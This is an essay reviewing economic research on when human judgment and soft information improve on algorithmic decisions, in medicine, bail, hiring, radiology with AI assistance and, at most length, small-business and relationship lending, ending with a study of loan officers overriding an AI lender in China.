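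Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Alur and colleagues looked at 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the characteristics the score uses. In most pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so swapping the decisions didn't change the number of mistakes. Swapping changed the number in 44 pairs, and in 42 of those it increased it. So when the doctors admitted only one patient in a pair, and only one needed to be admitted, they nearly always chose the right one.

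The doctors' extra knowledge may have been ordinary. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous. The score does not include them, and a patient's record may not either, but the patient can tell the doctor. The result means that no algorithm limited to those nine characteristics could capture everything the doctors used. An algorithm given a tenth characteristic, or the doctor's notes, might capture much more. The test therefore shows that a particular model lacks information, but it is little evidence of what machines in general could learn.

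The test is also hard to interpret when the human's judgment changes the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts the test to college advisers at Georgia State University. If an adviser chose students at random and sent them to see their instructors, and the visits helped, those students would do better than others with the same records. The adviser would then appear to have known something about them. The paper therefore treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, and proves that records of what advisers did and how students fared are not enough to determine whether an adviser has it.

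Their data come from a randomised trial in which five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with students and logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave. Five kinds of help passed the test. Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly aimed at the right students using context that the algorithm did not have. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances. These advisers are closer to the bank manager than emergency doctors are, because they met the same people repeatedly, but they could write down at least some of what they learned.

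### Why private information is not enough

Suppose the loan officer is right about her 40 applicants and the bank refuses them all. It avoids 10 bad loans but loses 30 good ones. That is worth doing only if a default costs the bank more than three times what a good loan earns. A person with real information can therefore make a bad decision by acting on it too readily.

People also overrule models for reasons unrelated to information. Sometimes the cause is noise. Alur and colleagues cite a study which found that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Sometimes it is bias, as when a loan officer trusts applicants who remind her of herself. She may also act out of self-interest, since a loan that goes bad may hurt her career, while no one finds out that an applicant she turned away would have repaid.

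Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found signs of such self-interest among bail judges. She compared decisions judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If so, some of their earlier strictness came from fear of blame rather than from anything they knew about the defendant.

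An officer's overrides mix all these things. Even if a few rest on a real broken leg, the bank may do better by ignoring every override, and it can find out only by looking at the results.

### Missing outcomes

However, the results are often missing. A bank that trusts its officer will refuse the 40 applicants she flagged and never learn whether they would have repaid. Economists call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases a decision-maker selected. The bank sees only that 6.25% of the other 160 defaulted. The officer may have removed the worst risks, or the model may have overstated the risk for everybody and the people she refused may have been as safe as the rest.

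The emergency-room study largely avoided this problem because the researchers could see whether patients whom the doctors sent home came back. The problem is harder to avoid with bail, because a defendant whom a judge detains before trial cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) show that the share of judges who do worse than an algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that every detained defendant would have behaved well or that none would have.

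Angelova and colleagues got around this problem in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Judges there got cases more or less at random, so they saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the later conduct of those defendants shows roughly how all defendants below that score would behave if released. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if one had. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't count as less accurate just for being more lenient.

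### Judges and hiring managers who overrule a score

The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the 2025 journal version.

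The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

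The judges hardly met the defendants, so this is not strong evidence that a few people have a special feel for them. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, then announced the decision by video in under five minutes. Most of their private information was therefore in the report, which might mention that the defendant was homeless or showed signs of mental illness. The algorithm did not use those details, though a later one could. The study therefore mainly shows how well people use written information that a simple scoring system leaves out. It doesn't test what a judge might learn from a long conversation.

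Hiring managers do talk to applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of success was how long new hires stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

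Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. If managers made exceptions only when an interview had taught them something useful, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires. But among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. At the firms that recorded output per hour, the exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers either.

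This is weaker evidence than the bail study, because the managers who made many exceptions may have differed in other ways. Hoffman and colleagues also had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been hires made after better-rated applicants said no. To partly address this, they looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Passed-over green and yellow applicants stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them. The comparison between passed-over greens and yellows pointed the same way but was too noisy to prove much. The jobs were also simple, with little teamwork, and Hoffman and colleagues say that a manager's impressions may be worth more in skilled work.

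### Radiologists with an AI beside them

An experiment can avoid missing outcomes by giving different people the same cases. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's estimate of the chance of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the diseases have no definitive test.

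The AI had only the X-ray but was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The clinical history brought radiologists' answers about 4% closer to the specialists' view, so it contained useful information that the AI lacked. When the AI gave similar scores to a patient with a disease and a patient without it, radiologists working without the AI's help tended to give the patient with the disease a higher probability, which is the pattern Alur and colleagues test for. A statistical combination of the AI's estimate and the radiologist's was more accurate than the AI alone.

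The radiologists could not combine the AI's estimates with their own judgement effectively. Seeing the estimates moved their answers towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence when much of it came from the same image they had just looked at. For example, if a faint shadow raised the AI's estimate of pneumonia and also made the radiologist suspect it, the radiologist would count the shadow twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that misjudging this overlap can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's prediction is informative. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct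 the mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone.

Although the paper is new, the AI in it dates from 2019. The clinical history was written down, and the AI lacked it mainly because privacy rules and other practical obstacles made such records hard to collect for training. A current model that can read both images and notes would leave radiologists with less information that only they have, at least in work like this, where they never meet the patient. People's tendency to double-count evidence might not change so quickly. An experiment of this length can't show whether radiologists would lose skill by relying on AI for years.

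Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. *ComplLLM* (2026) also notes this pattern in this kind of research. Teams tended to gain where the people alone had been better than the AI, and to lose where the AI alone had been better. Most of the AI tested is now out of date, and AI has probably overtaken people on more tasks since then. The result is evidence against a common way of using people's knowledge, but it does not show that they have none, because a team can do worse than the AI alone even if its human member knows something important.

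A more promising approach is to use human judgment only where it has proved helpful. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), which develops further tests of this kind, argues that doing so can improve predictions even where people are less accurate than the algorithm on average. But it is hard to identify where human judgment helps. Angelova and colleagues estimated that a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm, but had too few cases per judge to say reliably which ones. This would be harder still for a bank with a handful of officers who each meet a few unusual borrowers a year. *ComplLLM* instead trains a language model to search text for useful signals that a decision-maker has so far missed. If that works well, some of what now counts as private information will become available to the machine.

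### The Minab school strike

People in the loop may also lack the local knowledge that would justify having them there. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. Officials involved in a Pentagon review attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in a partisan newsletter piece, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The AI was Maven, a targeting system made by the American company Palantir. People living nearby presumably knew that the building was a school, but an officer who checks a target against old images has no more information about it than the software has. Palantir says there is no evidence that its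 software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon began its inquiry in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

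## How does unwritten knowledge work in relationship lending?

Economists use the term relationship lending for loans in which a bank relies on what it learns about a borrower through repeated personal dealings. A banker who lends to small firms may know a borrower for years, whereas the radiologists never met their patients and the bail judges saw each defendant for only a few minutes over video. The banker also has little other information. A large company has audited accounts, but the owner of a repair shop may have only some tax returns and a bank account that mixes the shop's money with the family's. If the bank makes the loan, repayment eventually shows whether the banker was right. For these reasons, economists have measured the value of unwritten knowledge more thoroughly in small-business lending than in most other kinds of decision.

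### Hard and soft information in one loan file

Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, describe hard information as quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on without personal contact. It also means the same thing whoever collected it, unlike soft information such as a bank manager's impression of her client.

Suppose the bank's file on the business owner who wants more time to repay has four entries. His sales fell by 12% last year, and he has missed two payments. The bank manager has scored his firm's management 5 out of 7 and added a note that reads, "Honest and careful. Not himself in March." The sales figure and the missed payments are hard information because someone at head office can interpret them as well as she can. The note is soft information. To use it, someone at head office would need to know how many of her clients she calls honest and what this man is usually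 like. The score is mostly soft too, even though it is a number, because a 5 from a strict manager may indicate better management than a 6 from a generous one.

Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, defines soft information slightly differently, as information that only the person who produced it can directly verify. By that definition, the news that a borrower has lost his largest customer is soft if the manager heard it over coffee and has no document to prove it, even though anyone can understand it. A good deal of soft information is therefore not tacit in Polanyi's sense. The manager can easily put it into words, but head office has trouble deciding how far to believe her.

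### How a banker comes to know a borrower

Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, describe relationship lending at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile. Its micro-credit division lends to firms with yearly sales below $110,000. A central department uses hard information to put each client in a risk category, which the loan officer cannot change. The officer estimates how much the client can afford to repay each month. Much of the business's income and the household's spending has no formal record, so the officer visits the business to work out the amounts. Clients also ask their officers when to borrow and how much, so an officer may hear about a plan before the client applies for a loan.

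Repeated contact gives the officer a baseline, such as the bank manager's memory of her client at earlier meetings. The client's account history is hard information, but the manager may be the only person at the bank who knows that the deposit missing since January used to come from his largest customer. Suppliers and neighbours can tell her whether he pays his bills, and he may tell her things himself. Drexler and Schoar cite Uzzi and Lancaster, who interviewed loan officers in Chicago and found that borrowers shared private information only where the two sides had close ties. This makes sense, because a borrower takes a risk when he admits to a stranger that he may have to sell the shop.

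Officers at BancoEstado probably had only a rough knowledge of most of their clients. The average officer had 339 active clients, and the average client had been with their current officer for 22 months.

Even so, relationships seem to help small firms borrow. In *The Benefits of Lending Relationships*, Petersen and Rajan (1994) analysed a US Small Business Administration survey of small firms. Firms with close ties to a lender could get more credit, but the ties had less effect on the interest rate. Firms that borrowed from several lenders got less credit and paid more for it. The survey cannot fully separate cause from effect, because a firm in trouble may go to several banks after its own bank has said no.

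In 2014, Wang tried to estimate the monetary value of loan officers' judgment. A Chinese lender made unsecured loans to households and small businesses and assigned the applications to its officers at random. Wang compared the profits on about 32,000 borrowers with what the lender would have earned from an algorithm that used more than 700 recorded facts about each one. He fitted the algorithm to the repayments that followed, which gave it an unfair advantage. The average officer still added about $35 of profit per loan and cost about $11, though some officers did worse than the algorithm. The officers worked from files that included references, notes and photographs, so their advantage may not have come from knowing anyone personally. Current AI can also read such files, so the result is a poor guide to what officers would add today.

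### Why an officer may not bother to find out

Stein wanted to explain why banks that merge tend to cut their lending to small businesses, including loans that would have been profitable on average. In his example, a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, comes to believe that the head of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking. If the officer runs an independent local bank, he can lend based on that belief.

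In a large bank, the Little Rock loan officer has to compete with other offices for funds. Stein assumes that every officer wants more money to lend, so the Little Rock officer would praise his borrowers whatever he had found out about them. Head office knows this and cannot trust his reports. It has its own rough idea of which regions are doing well, and may move the money to Tulsa instead. What the officer learned about his borrowers would then be useless. Because he expects this, he puts less effort into learning about them.

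In a simplified example, suppose a loan officer will make the effort to get to know a borrower only if he expects to gain more than 3, and that he gains 5 if the bank acts on what he learns. If he has the authority to make the lending decision himself, he gains 5, so he makes the effort. If head office follows his reports only 40% of the time, his expected gain is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so he doesn't. The bank then lacks the knowledge because he never acquires it, not because it gets lost on its way up the hierarchy. Head office would have to follow his reports more than 60% of the time to make the effort worthwhile.

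The effect in Stein's own model is milder. Each office has two possible projects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and two units of money. Knowing which is which helps only if one project is good and the other bad, because the officer can then put both units into the good one. That happens half the time. If g(1) and g(2) are the returns on one and two units in a good project, and b(1) is the return on one unit in a bad one, an independent banker's gain from being informed is:

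Δ = ½ [g(2) − g(1) − b(1)]

With Stein's illustrative returns of 0.19, 0.10 and 0.05, this comes to 0.02. Now put two such offices under one head office, which has a probability q of finding out whether either office has two good projects. If only one does, head office gives it all the money. An officer with one good and one bad project therefore loses everything when head office's research succeeds and the other office turns out to have two good projects, which has a probability of q × ¼. His gain from being informed falls to:

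(1 − q/4) Δ

Even if head office always succeeds, his reward falls by only a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.015. How much this matters depends on how strongly his effort responds to the smaller reward. A large bank also gains by moving money to where prospects are best. Stein proves only that the small bank can do better when information is soft.

The result reverses with hard information. An officer who can show head office a mortgage applicant's tax returns can win more money for his branch, so he has more reason to investigate than an independent banker does. Stein adds that if officers can turn soft information into hard information by documenting it, they will spend too much time on reports and too little on getting to know people.

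The model assumes that officers do not respond to pay, but real banks do use pay as an incentive. BancoEstado's officers can earn a bonus of up to 20% of their salary, depending on how much they lend and how many of their clients default. In principle, a bank could also pay officers for reports that turn out to be right, which would give them a reason to visit borrowers even if they had no power to approve loans. But the bank would have to wait months or years to see whether a loan succeeded, and it would never learn how the loans it refused would have turned out.

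Some direct evidence supports Stein's mechanism. Liberti (2003), in *Initiative, Incentives and Soft Information*, studied a foreign bank in Argentina that changed its hierarchy between 1999 and 2001, and used surveys of its corporate clients to measure how hard their account managers worked. The managers who gained authority put more effort into collecting soft information.

### What happens to an impression on its way to head office

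Petersen and Rajan (2002), in *Does Distance Still Matter?*, found that American small firms were borrowing from lenders farther and farther away. Well before current AI, banks were relying more on records and less on visits. Researchers have a harder time seeing what banks lost by doing so, because few banks let them read their files.

*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) uses the files of 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. These were large firms, with annual sales above 50 million pesos. For each firm, a loan officer collected financial ratios and gave scores from 1 to 7 for qualities such as the professionalism of the management. Depending on the firm, either the loan officer or someone at one of four higher levels then made the final decision.

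At the two lowest approval levels, the officer's subjective scores strongly influenced how much the bank lent. From the third level up, they counted for much less and the financial ratios for much more. An increase of a hundredth of a standard deviation in a firm's subjective score raised its credit limit by about 0.7 percentage points less at the higher levels than at the lower ones, while the same increase in its financial ratios raised the limit by about 0.8 percentage points more. Differences between officers do not explain the pattern, because the bank's rules fixed the approval level before the officer began collecting information, and Liberti and Mian got similar results when they compared firms handled by the same officer.

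The loan officer's subjective scores lost influence suddenly at the third level, apparently because of where the decision-makers worked. Those at the second level always sat in the same branch as the loan officer, and those at the top two levels never did. At the third level, 17 firms had a decision-maker in the same branch and 37 had one elsewhere. The scores lost influence mainly when the two people worked in different places, and they lost less when the loan officer had been at the bank for at least seven years. Every decision-maker could read the same number on the same form, so the distant ones presumably lacked a sense of what a 5 from that particular colleague meant.

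It is less clear that the bank was harmed. Liberti and Mian found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between firms approved at high and low levels of the bank's hierarchy, but they warn that Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 makes those outcomes hard to interpret.

A more recent study, *Can soft information survive organizational distance?* by Cerchiello, Filomeni and colleagues, does link officers' impressions to later defaults. It examined 550 loan applications by Italian companies to a large European bank in 2011 and 2012. Loan officers attached written comments, and a program scored each comment by subtracting its negative words from its positive ones and adjusting for length. Applicants with more positive comments were more likely to get a loan and less likely to default. With the firm's credit rating and size held constant, a comment one standard deviation more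 positive was associated with a default risk about 30% lower.

Positive comments helped an applicant less if the branch was far from headquarters, yet comments from distant branches were, if anything, better at predicting who would default. Cerchiello and colleagues suggest that distant officers wrote more carefully because their reputations depended on their comments. If so, headquarters was giving less weight to the comments it had most reason to trust. The pattern was weaker for clients who also bought other services from the bank, and counting words is a crude way to analyze comments. The firms also had turnovers of at least €150 million, so they had far better records than a small shop. Still, the result suggests that some soft information remains useful when written down, and that the bigger difficulty may be getting someone far away to use it properly.

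### When the loan officer leaves

Drexler and Schoar measured what a bank loses when the loan officer who knows a client is gone. They followed 187,000 borrowers and 480 loan officers at BancoEstado from 2006 to 2008 and looked at what happened to clients when their officer was away.

In a typical month, 5.98% of clients got a new loan. When their loan officer was absent, the figure fell by 1.18 percentage points, or about a fifth, partly because replacement officers approved fewer applications and partly because clients applied less often. During these absences, the chance that a client who was up to date would miss a payment also rose by about a fifth, or 0.87 percentage points from a base of 4.04%.

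Officers left for different reasons, and the reason affected whether they were able and willing to brief their replacements. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Why the officer was absent | Chance to brief the replacement | New loans | Missed payments | Default by clients already over 60 days late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious illness | Little or none | −1.19 | +0.95 | No clear change |
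| Maternity leave | Months of notice | −1.03 | +0.76 | +8.54 |
| Resignation | A few weeks, and a reputation to protect | Little change | +1.16 | No clear change |
| Dismissal | Perhaps some time, but no reason to help | −1.77 | +0.92 | +12.28 |

Resignations are the most interesting test of the claim that people are necessary. Officers who resigned had usually found a job at another bank, wanted to protect their reputation in a small industry, and had a few weeks to hand over their work. Their clients went on borrowing much as before, even those with poor credit scores. This suggests that an officer can pass on much of what matters for a lending decision to a colleague who will listen. If so, this knowledge is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. However, only 15 officers resigned, so the evidence is thin. Maternity leave fits the idea only partly. Approval rates held up, but clients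 applied less, and many had taken out a loan just before their officer left.

Missed payments rose in all four cases, including after resignations, so a good briefing did not transfer whatever had kept clients paying on time. That may have been loyalty to the officer or the officer's visits to clients who fell behind, neither of which is really information about the borrower. The study therefore measures the value of the whole relationship, of which the officer's knowledge is only a part.

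The evidence from differences between clients is also mixed. When an officer fell ill, clients with small loans or low credit scores lost the most access to credit, as expected if officers had been filling gaps in the hard information. But clients who had been with their officer for a long time did not suffer more than recent ones, which Drexler and Schoar found surprising. Long-standing clients should have suffered more if the bank had mainly lost knowledge built up over years.

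Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, report similar harm across banks in Brazil. High staff turnover made banks riskier and less profitable, especially when it reduced experience among loan officers.

### Favouritism and captive borrowers

An officer can misreport impressions that nobody else can check. When BancoEstado dismissed officers, their replacements were especially likely to turn down clients who had been with the old officer for a long time. Drexler and Schoar think the dismissed officers had been renewing bad loans to hide earlier mistakes. They found little evidence that officers in general lent to friends and family on easy terms. Other research has found that officers hold back bad news about their borrowers. In a study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, officers who expected a colleague to take over their clients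 wrote more accurate reports, with more bad news in them.

More supervision can help with this, but it can also make lending worse. Skrastins and Vig, in *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, studied a reorganisation of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that gained layers of hierarchy lent less, on more standardised terms, and their loans performed worse. But hierarchical branches did comparatively well where there was a lot of corruption. The value of an officer's discretion therefore depends partly on how honest the officer is likely to be.

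Borrowers can suffer from soft information even when the officer is honest. Suppose a firm's bank knows that the firm is a good risk, but other banks have only its thin records. If the firm looks for a new lender, the others may suspect that its own bank has turned it down. This makes it harder for the firm to leave, so its bank can charge more than it would if other banks had the same information. Agarwal and Hauswald, whose work Drexler and Schoar cite, found that firms close to their bank got larger loans but paid more for them. In Chile, only 11% of the clients whom a replacement officer refused managed to borrow elsewhere. Darmouni (2016), in *Estimating Informational Frictions in Sticky Relationships*, estimates that other lenders' suspicion of firms seeking a new bank explains 10% of the fall in American corporate lending during the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

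Being tied to one bank also helps some firms. Petersen and Rajan (1994), in *The Effect of Credit Market Competition on Lending Relationships*, argue that a bank with few competitors is more willing to finance a firm that is short of credit, because a firm that does well will probably remain a customer and the bank can share in its success. A bank with many competitors might lose the firm to one of them as soon as it became profitable.

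### Busy days, sales habits and fellow feeling

Soft information is also easy to misread. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) studied a large American credit union, a lender that its customers own. Employees wrote notes about their conversations with customers, and loan officers could use what they knew to overrule the automatic credit guidelines. The researchers counted how many words in the notes concerned a borrower's family, work or feelings, or an employee's own assessment. On average, loans with more of these words in their notes turned out better.

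Loans approved using soft information turned out worse in some circumstances. When officers approved loans just before a weekend, a one-standard-deviation increase in soft information raised the credit union's loan write-off rate by 36% of its average, compared with using no soft information. Similar problems appeared on busy days, among officers who used to work in sales, and when the officer and the borrower were both men. None of these conditions affected how well officers used hard information such as credit scores. Presumably, notes about a borrower's divorce and new job take more thought to interpret late on a Friday, while a debt ratio does not.

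Experience at the credit union reduced the harm from distraction, but not the harm from a sales background or shared gender. The harm was also smaller when the approving officer had personally written most of the notes, which fits the idea that soft information loses meaning as it passes to someone else. Most of the loans went to consumers, so the effects may differ in size for small firms. Still, these effects are a reason to doubt that a manager's unease is equally valuable at all times and about all clients.

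Some officers may also be better than others at collecting soft information. Bose, Filomeni and Tabacco (2024), in *Does Soft Information Mitigate Gender Bias in Corporate Lending?*, also used 550 applications from 2011 and 2012 by mid-sized companies to a major European bank. They found that women who used soft information to adjust a firm's rating granted more credit than men, with fewer defaults. They attribute this partly to the women's deeper relationships with clients and partly to the heavier penalties women faced for mistakes.

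### Whom the officer gets to know

Soft information helps an applicant only if the lender has it and is willing to use it. Muckley, Tao and Zhao (2026), in *Soft information imbalance is bad for fair credit allocation*, examined American mortgage applications from 2018 to 2023, using data that cover about 90% of the mortgages lenders made. They inferred how much a bank's officers relied on soft information from the share of variation in its decisions that the recorded facts about applicants could not explain. In 73% of counties, officers seemed to use more soft information for white applicants than for racial and ethnic minority applicants.

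Where the gap was wider, banks turned down minority applicants more often, and the loans that minority borrowers did get performed worse. This combination suggests that officers were judging minority applicants more by averages, and so were less able to tell good risks from bad. If officers had simply held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those they approved should have defaulted less. Interest rates did not differ, probably because computers set them largely from hard information.

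The measure is indirect, since the part of a decision that recorded facts cannot explain may also reflect whims, errors and favouritism. Muckley and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of officers' judgment using changes in local sunshine, which affects people's moods but has no obvious bearing on whether an applicant will repay. They suggest that banks could narrow the gap by hiring more minority loan officers, training current officers, and moving money to branches that are short of it, because officers rely more on soft information when they have less to lend.

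## What do loan officers add once an AI makes the recommendation?

From 2016 to 2020, a lending company in Zhejiang, in eastern China, relied on loan officers alone to assess small-business owners who applied for loans. In 2021 it gave every decision to an AI model. In mid-2023 it hired experienced loan officers from other lenders, who now decide on each application after seeing the AI's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates what these officers add.

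The company's return to human decisions isn't evidence that the AI did badly. Regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for high risks by charging more. The company also faced more competition and wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, and soft information probably matters more in assessing them. Its clients and prices changed along with its decision-makers, so comparing profits across the three periods would reveal little about the officers.

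The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including the central bank's credit records and data on what applicants buy. It relies on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting some errors of the earlier ones. For each applicant, it recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then makes the decision and writes down the reasons. These officers don't have years of dealings with a client to draw on, as the bank manager does, but they can ask questions, which this AI can't.

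### An extra 1,044 yuan per loan

Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these borrowers. On average, the officers also set a higher credit limit than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), charged a lower interest rate (14.5% against 18.2%) and kept the credit open for longer (25 months against 17).

Chen and colleagues estimate that loan officers added 1,044 yuan, or about 9%, to the profit on the average loan, which earned 13,153 yuan rather than the 12,109 yuan it would have earned on the AI's terms. The officers did better than the AI on 57% of loans and worse on 43%. Their average gain was only 0.21 yuan per 100 yuan borrowed, with a standard deviation of 6.16 yuan, and the worst losses were about twice as large as the best gains.

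The average officer approved about 790 loans in the year and, if the estimate is right, added more than 800,000 yuan, which is probably well above an officer's pay. But the profit figures leave out that pay and the cost of chasing late borrowers. About 16% of the loans were at least ten days late at some point. The company nearly always got its money back, partly because its collectors may shame borrowers by contacting their relatives and business associates. So the officers' decisions mostly affected how much interest the company earned, and seldom whether it lost the money it had lent.

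### What would the AI have earned?

Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned by following the AI, and their worked example shows how much the estimate depends on their method. The AI recommended lending one borrower up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer allowed up to 200,000 yuan at 13.8%, the borrower took 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Because the AI's limit was half the officer's, they assume the borrower would have taken half as much under the AI. That 50,000 yuan loan would have earned 3,491 yuan, so they credit the officer with the difference of 2,442 yuan.

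But the AI's limit would have allowed the borrower to take the full 100,000 yuan. If the borrower had done so at the AI's higher interest rate, the loan would have earned 6,982 yuan (twice 3,491), so the officer's decision would have cost the company about 1,049 yuan. Chen and colleagues defend their method by showing that borrowers with higher limits borrow more, almost in proportion. That may be partly because officers give higher limits to people who want more money. However, a borrower offered 15.8% might have gone to a competitor, and the company would have earned nothing.

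The method also assumes that money the AI would not have lent earns nothing. This is fair if the company has spare funds, but not if it could have lent the money to someone else. The assumption matters because more than a third of the variation in the officers' measured contribution comes from how far the officer's credit limit was above or below the AI's.

In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu is most troubled by another assumption, that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms. Suppose an officer doubles the loan the AI recommended and the borrower then can't keep up the payments. The default should count against the officer, but the study assumes the AI's smaller loan would have defaulted too. When the AI recommended refusing a loan, Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to other people at the previous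 month's average rate, but they give these hypothetical loans the repayment record of the person the AI turned down. Bad loans that the AI advised against therefore reduce its estimated profit. Chen and colleagues got similar results for most of the factors they studied when they excluded loans that defaulted, but this also excludes some of the officers' worst mistakes.

Privacy law stops the company from keeping records of applicants it refused, so the study has a version of the missing-outcomes problem in bail research. The company told Chen and colleagues that officers rarely refuse anyone the AI approves. Liu would like to see the actual refusal rate for these applicants. If it is below 5%, the missing records matter little, but a rate of 20–30% would call for much more caution. Liu suspects that the missing records make soft information look more useful than it is, because the remaining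 notes come from cases where the officer liked what the applicant said.

The 9% gain is therefore a rough estimate, and the true effect could be a loss. Liu suggests a simpler test that would take only the loans that both the officer and the AI approved, and compare what the officers changed with how promptly the borrowers paid.

### Sons, lawsuits and hometowns

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to know when officers do better or worse than the AI, and used the officers' written reasons to find out. The table shows how much the officers' contribution differed, in yuan per 100 yuan borrowed, between loans with a given feature and loans without it. Italics mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

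| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives would support the borrower | 13% | +0.46 | *+0.20* | +0.79 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Officer wrote a long note | 25% | +0.37 | *+0.26* | +0.48 |
| Client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | *+0.15* |
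| Officer discussed the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 | *+0.02* | +0.47 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | *−0.31* |
| Officer was behind on the day's approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Application came from a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | *−0.20* |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
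| Officer decided just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 | *−0.22* | −0.85 |
| Officer decided at a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | *0.00* | −0.60 |

The soft information that helped was mostly simple. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and would support the business. Another learned that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. This knowledge was dispersed but not tacit, since the applicants could pass it on to a stranger on a video call. The officer still had to judge whether the daughters meant it, which may take more skill.

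Family support also seems to have helped largely because officers lent more to borrowers who had it. When Chen and colleagues assumed instead that people borrow the same amount under any limit that allows it, the benefit of family support shrank to 0.13 yuan and could have been due to chance. The benefit of explaining a lawsuit or odd cash flow also shrank, but remained detectable. So did the harm from shared hometowns, remote areas, falling behind and loans elsewhere. This study provides firmer evidence of officers' weaknesses than of their strengths.

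The hometown result fits poorly with the idea that people are valuable because they know a place. Officers from the borrower's province did worse than colleagues from far away, even though they should understand the borrower's circumstances better. Chen and colleagues blame favouritism, such as officers charging borrowers from their own province too little interest. But a Chinese province can have tens of millions of inhabitants, so an officer from the same one may not know the borrower's town.

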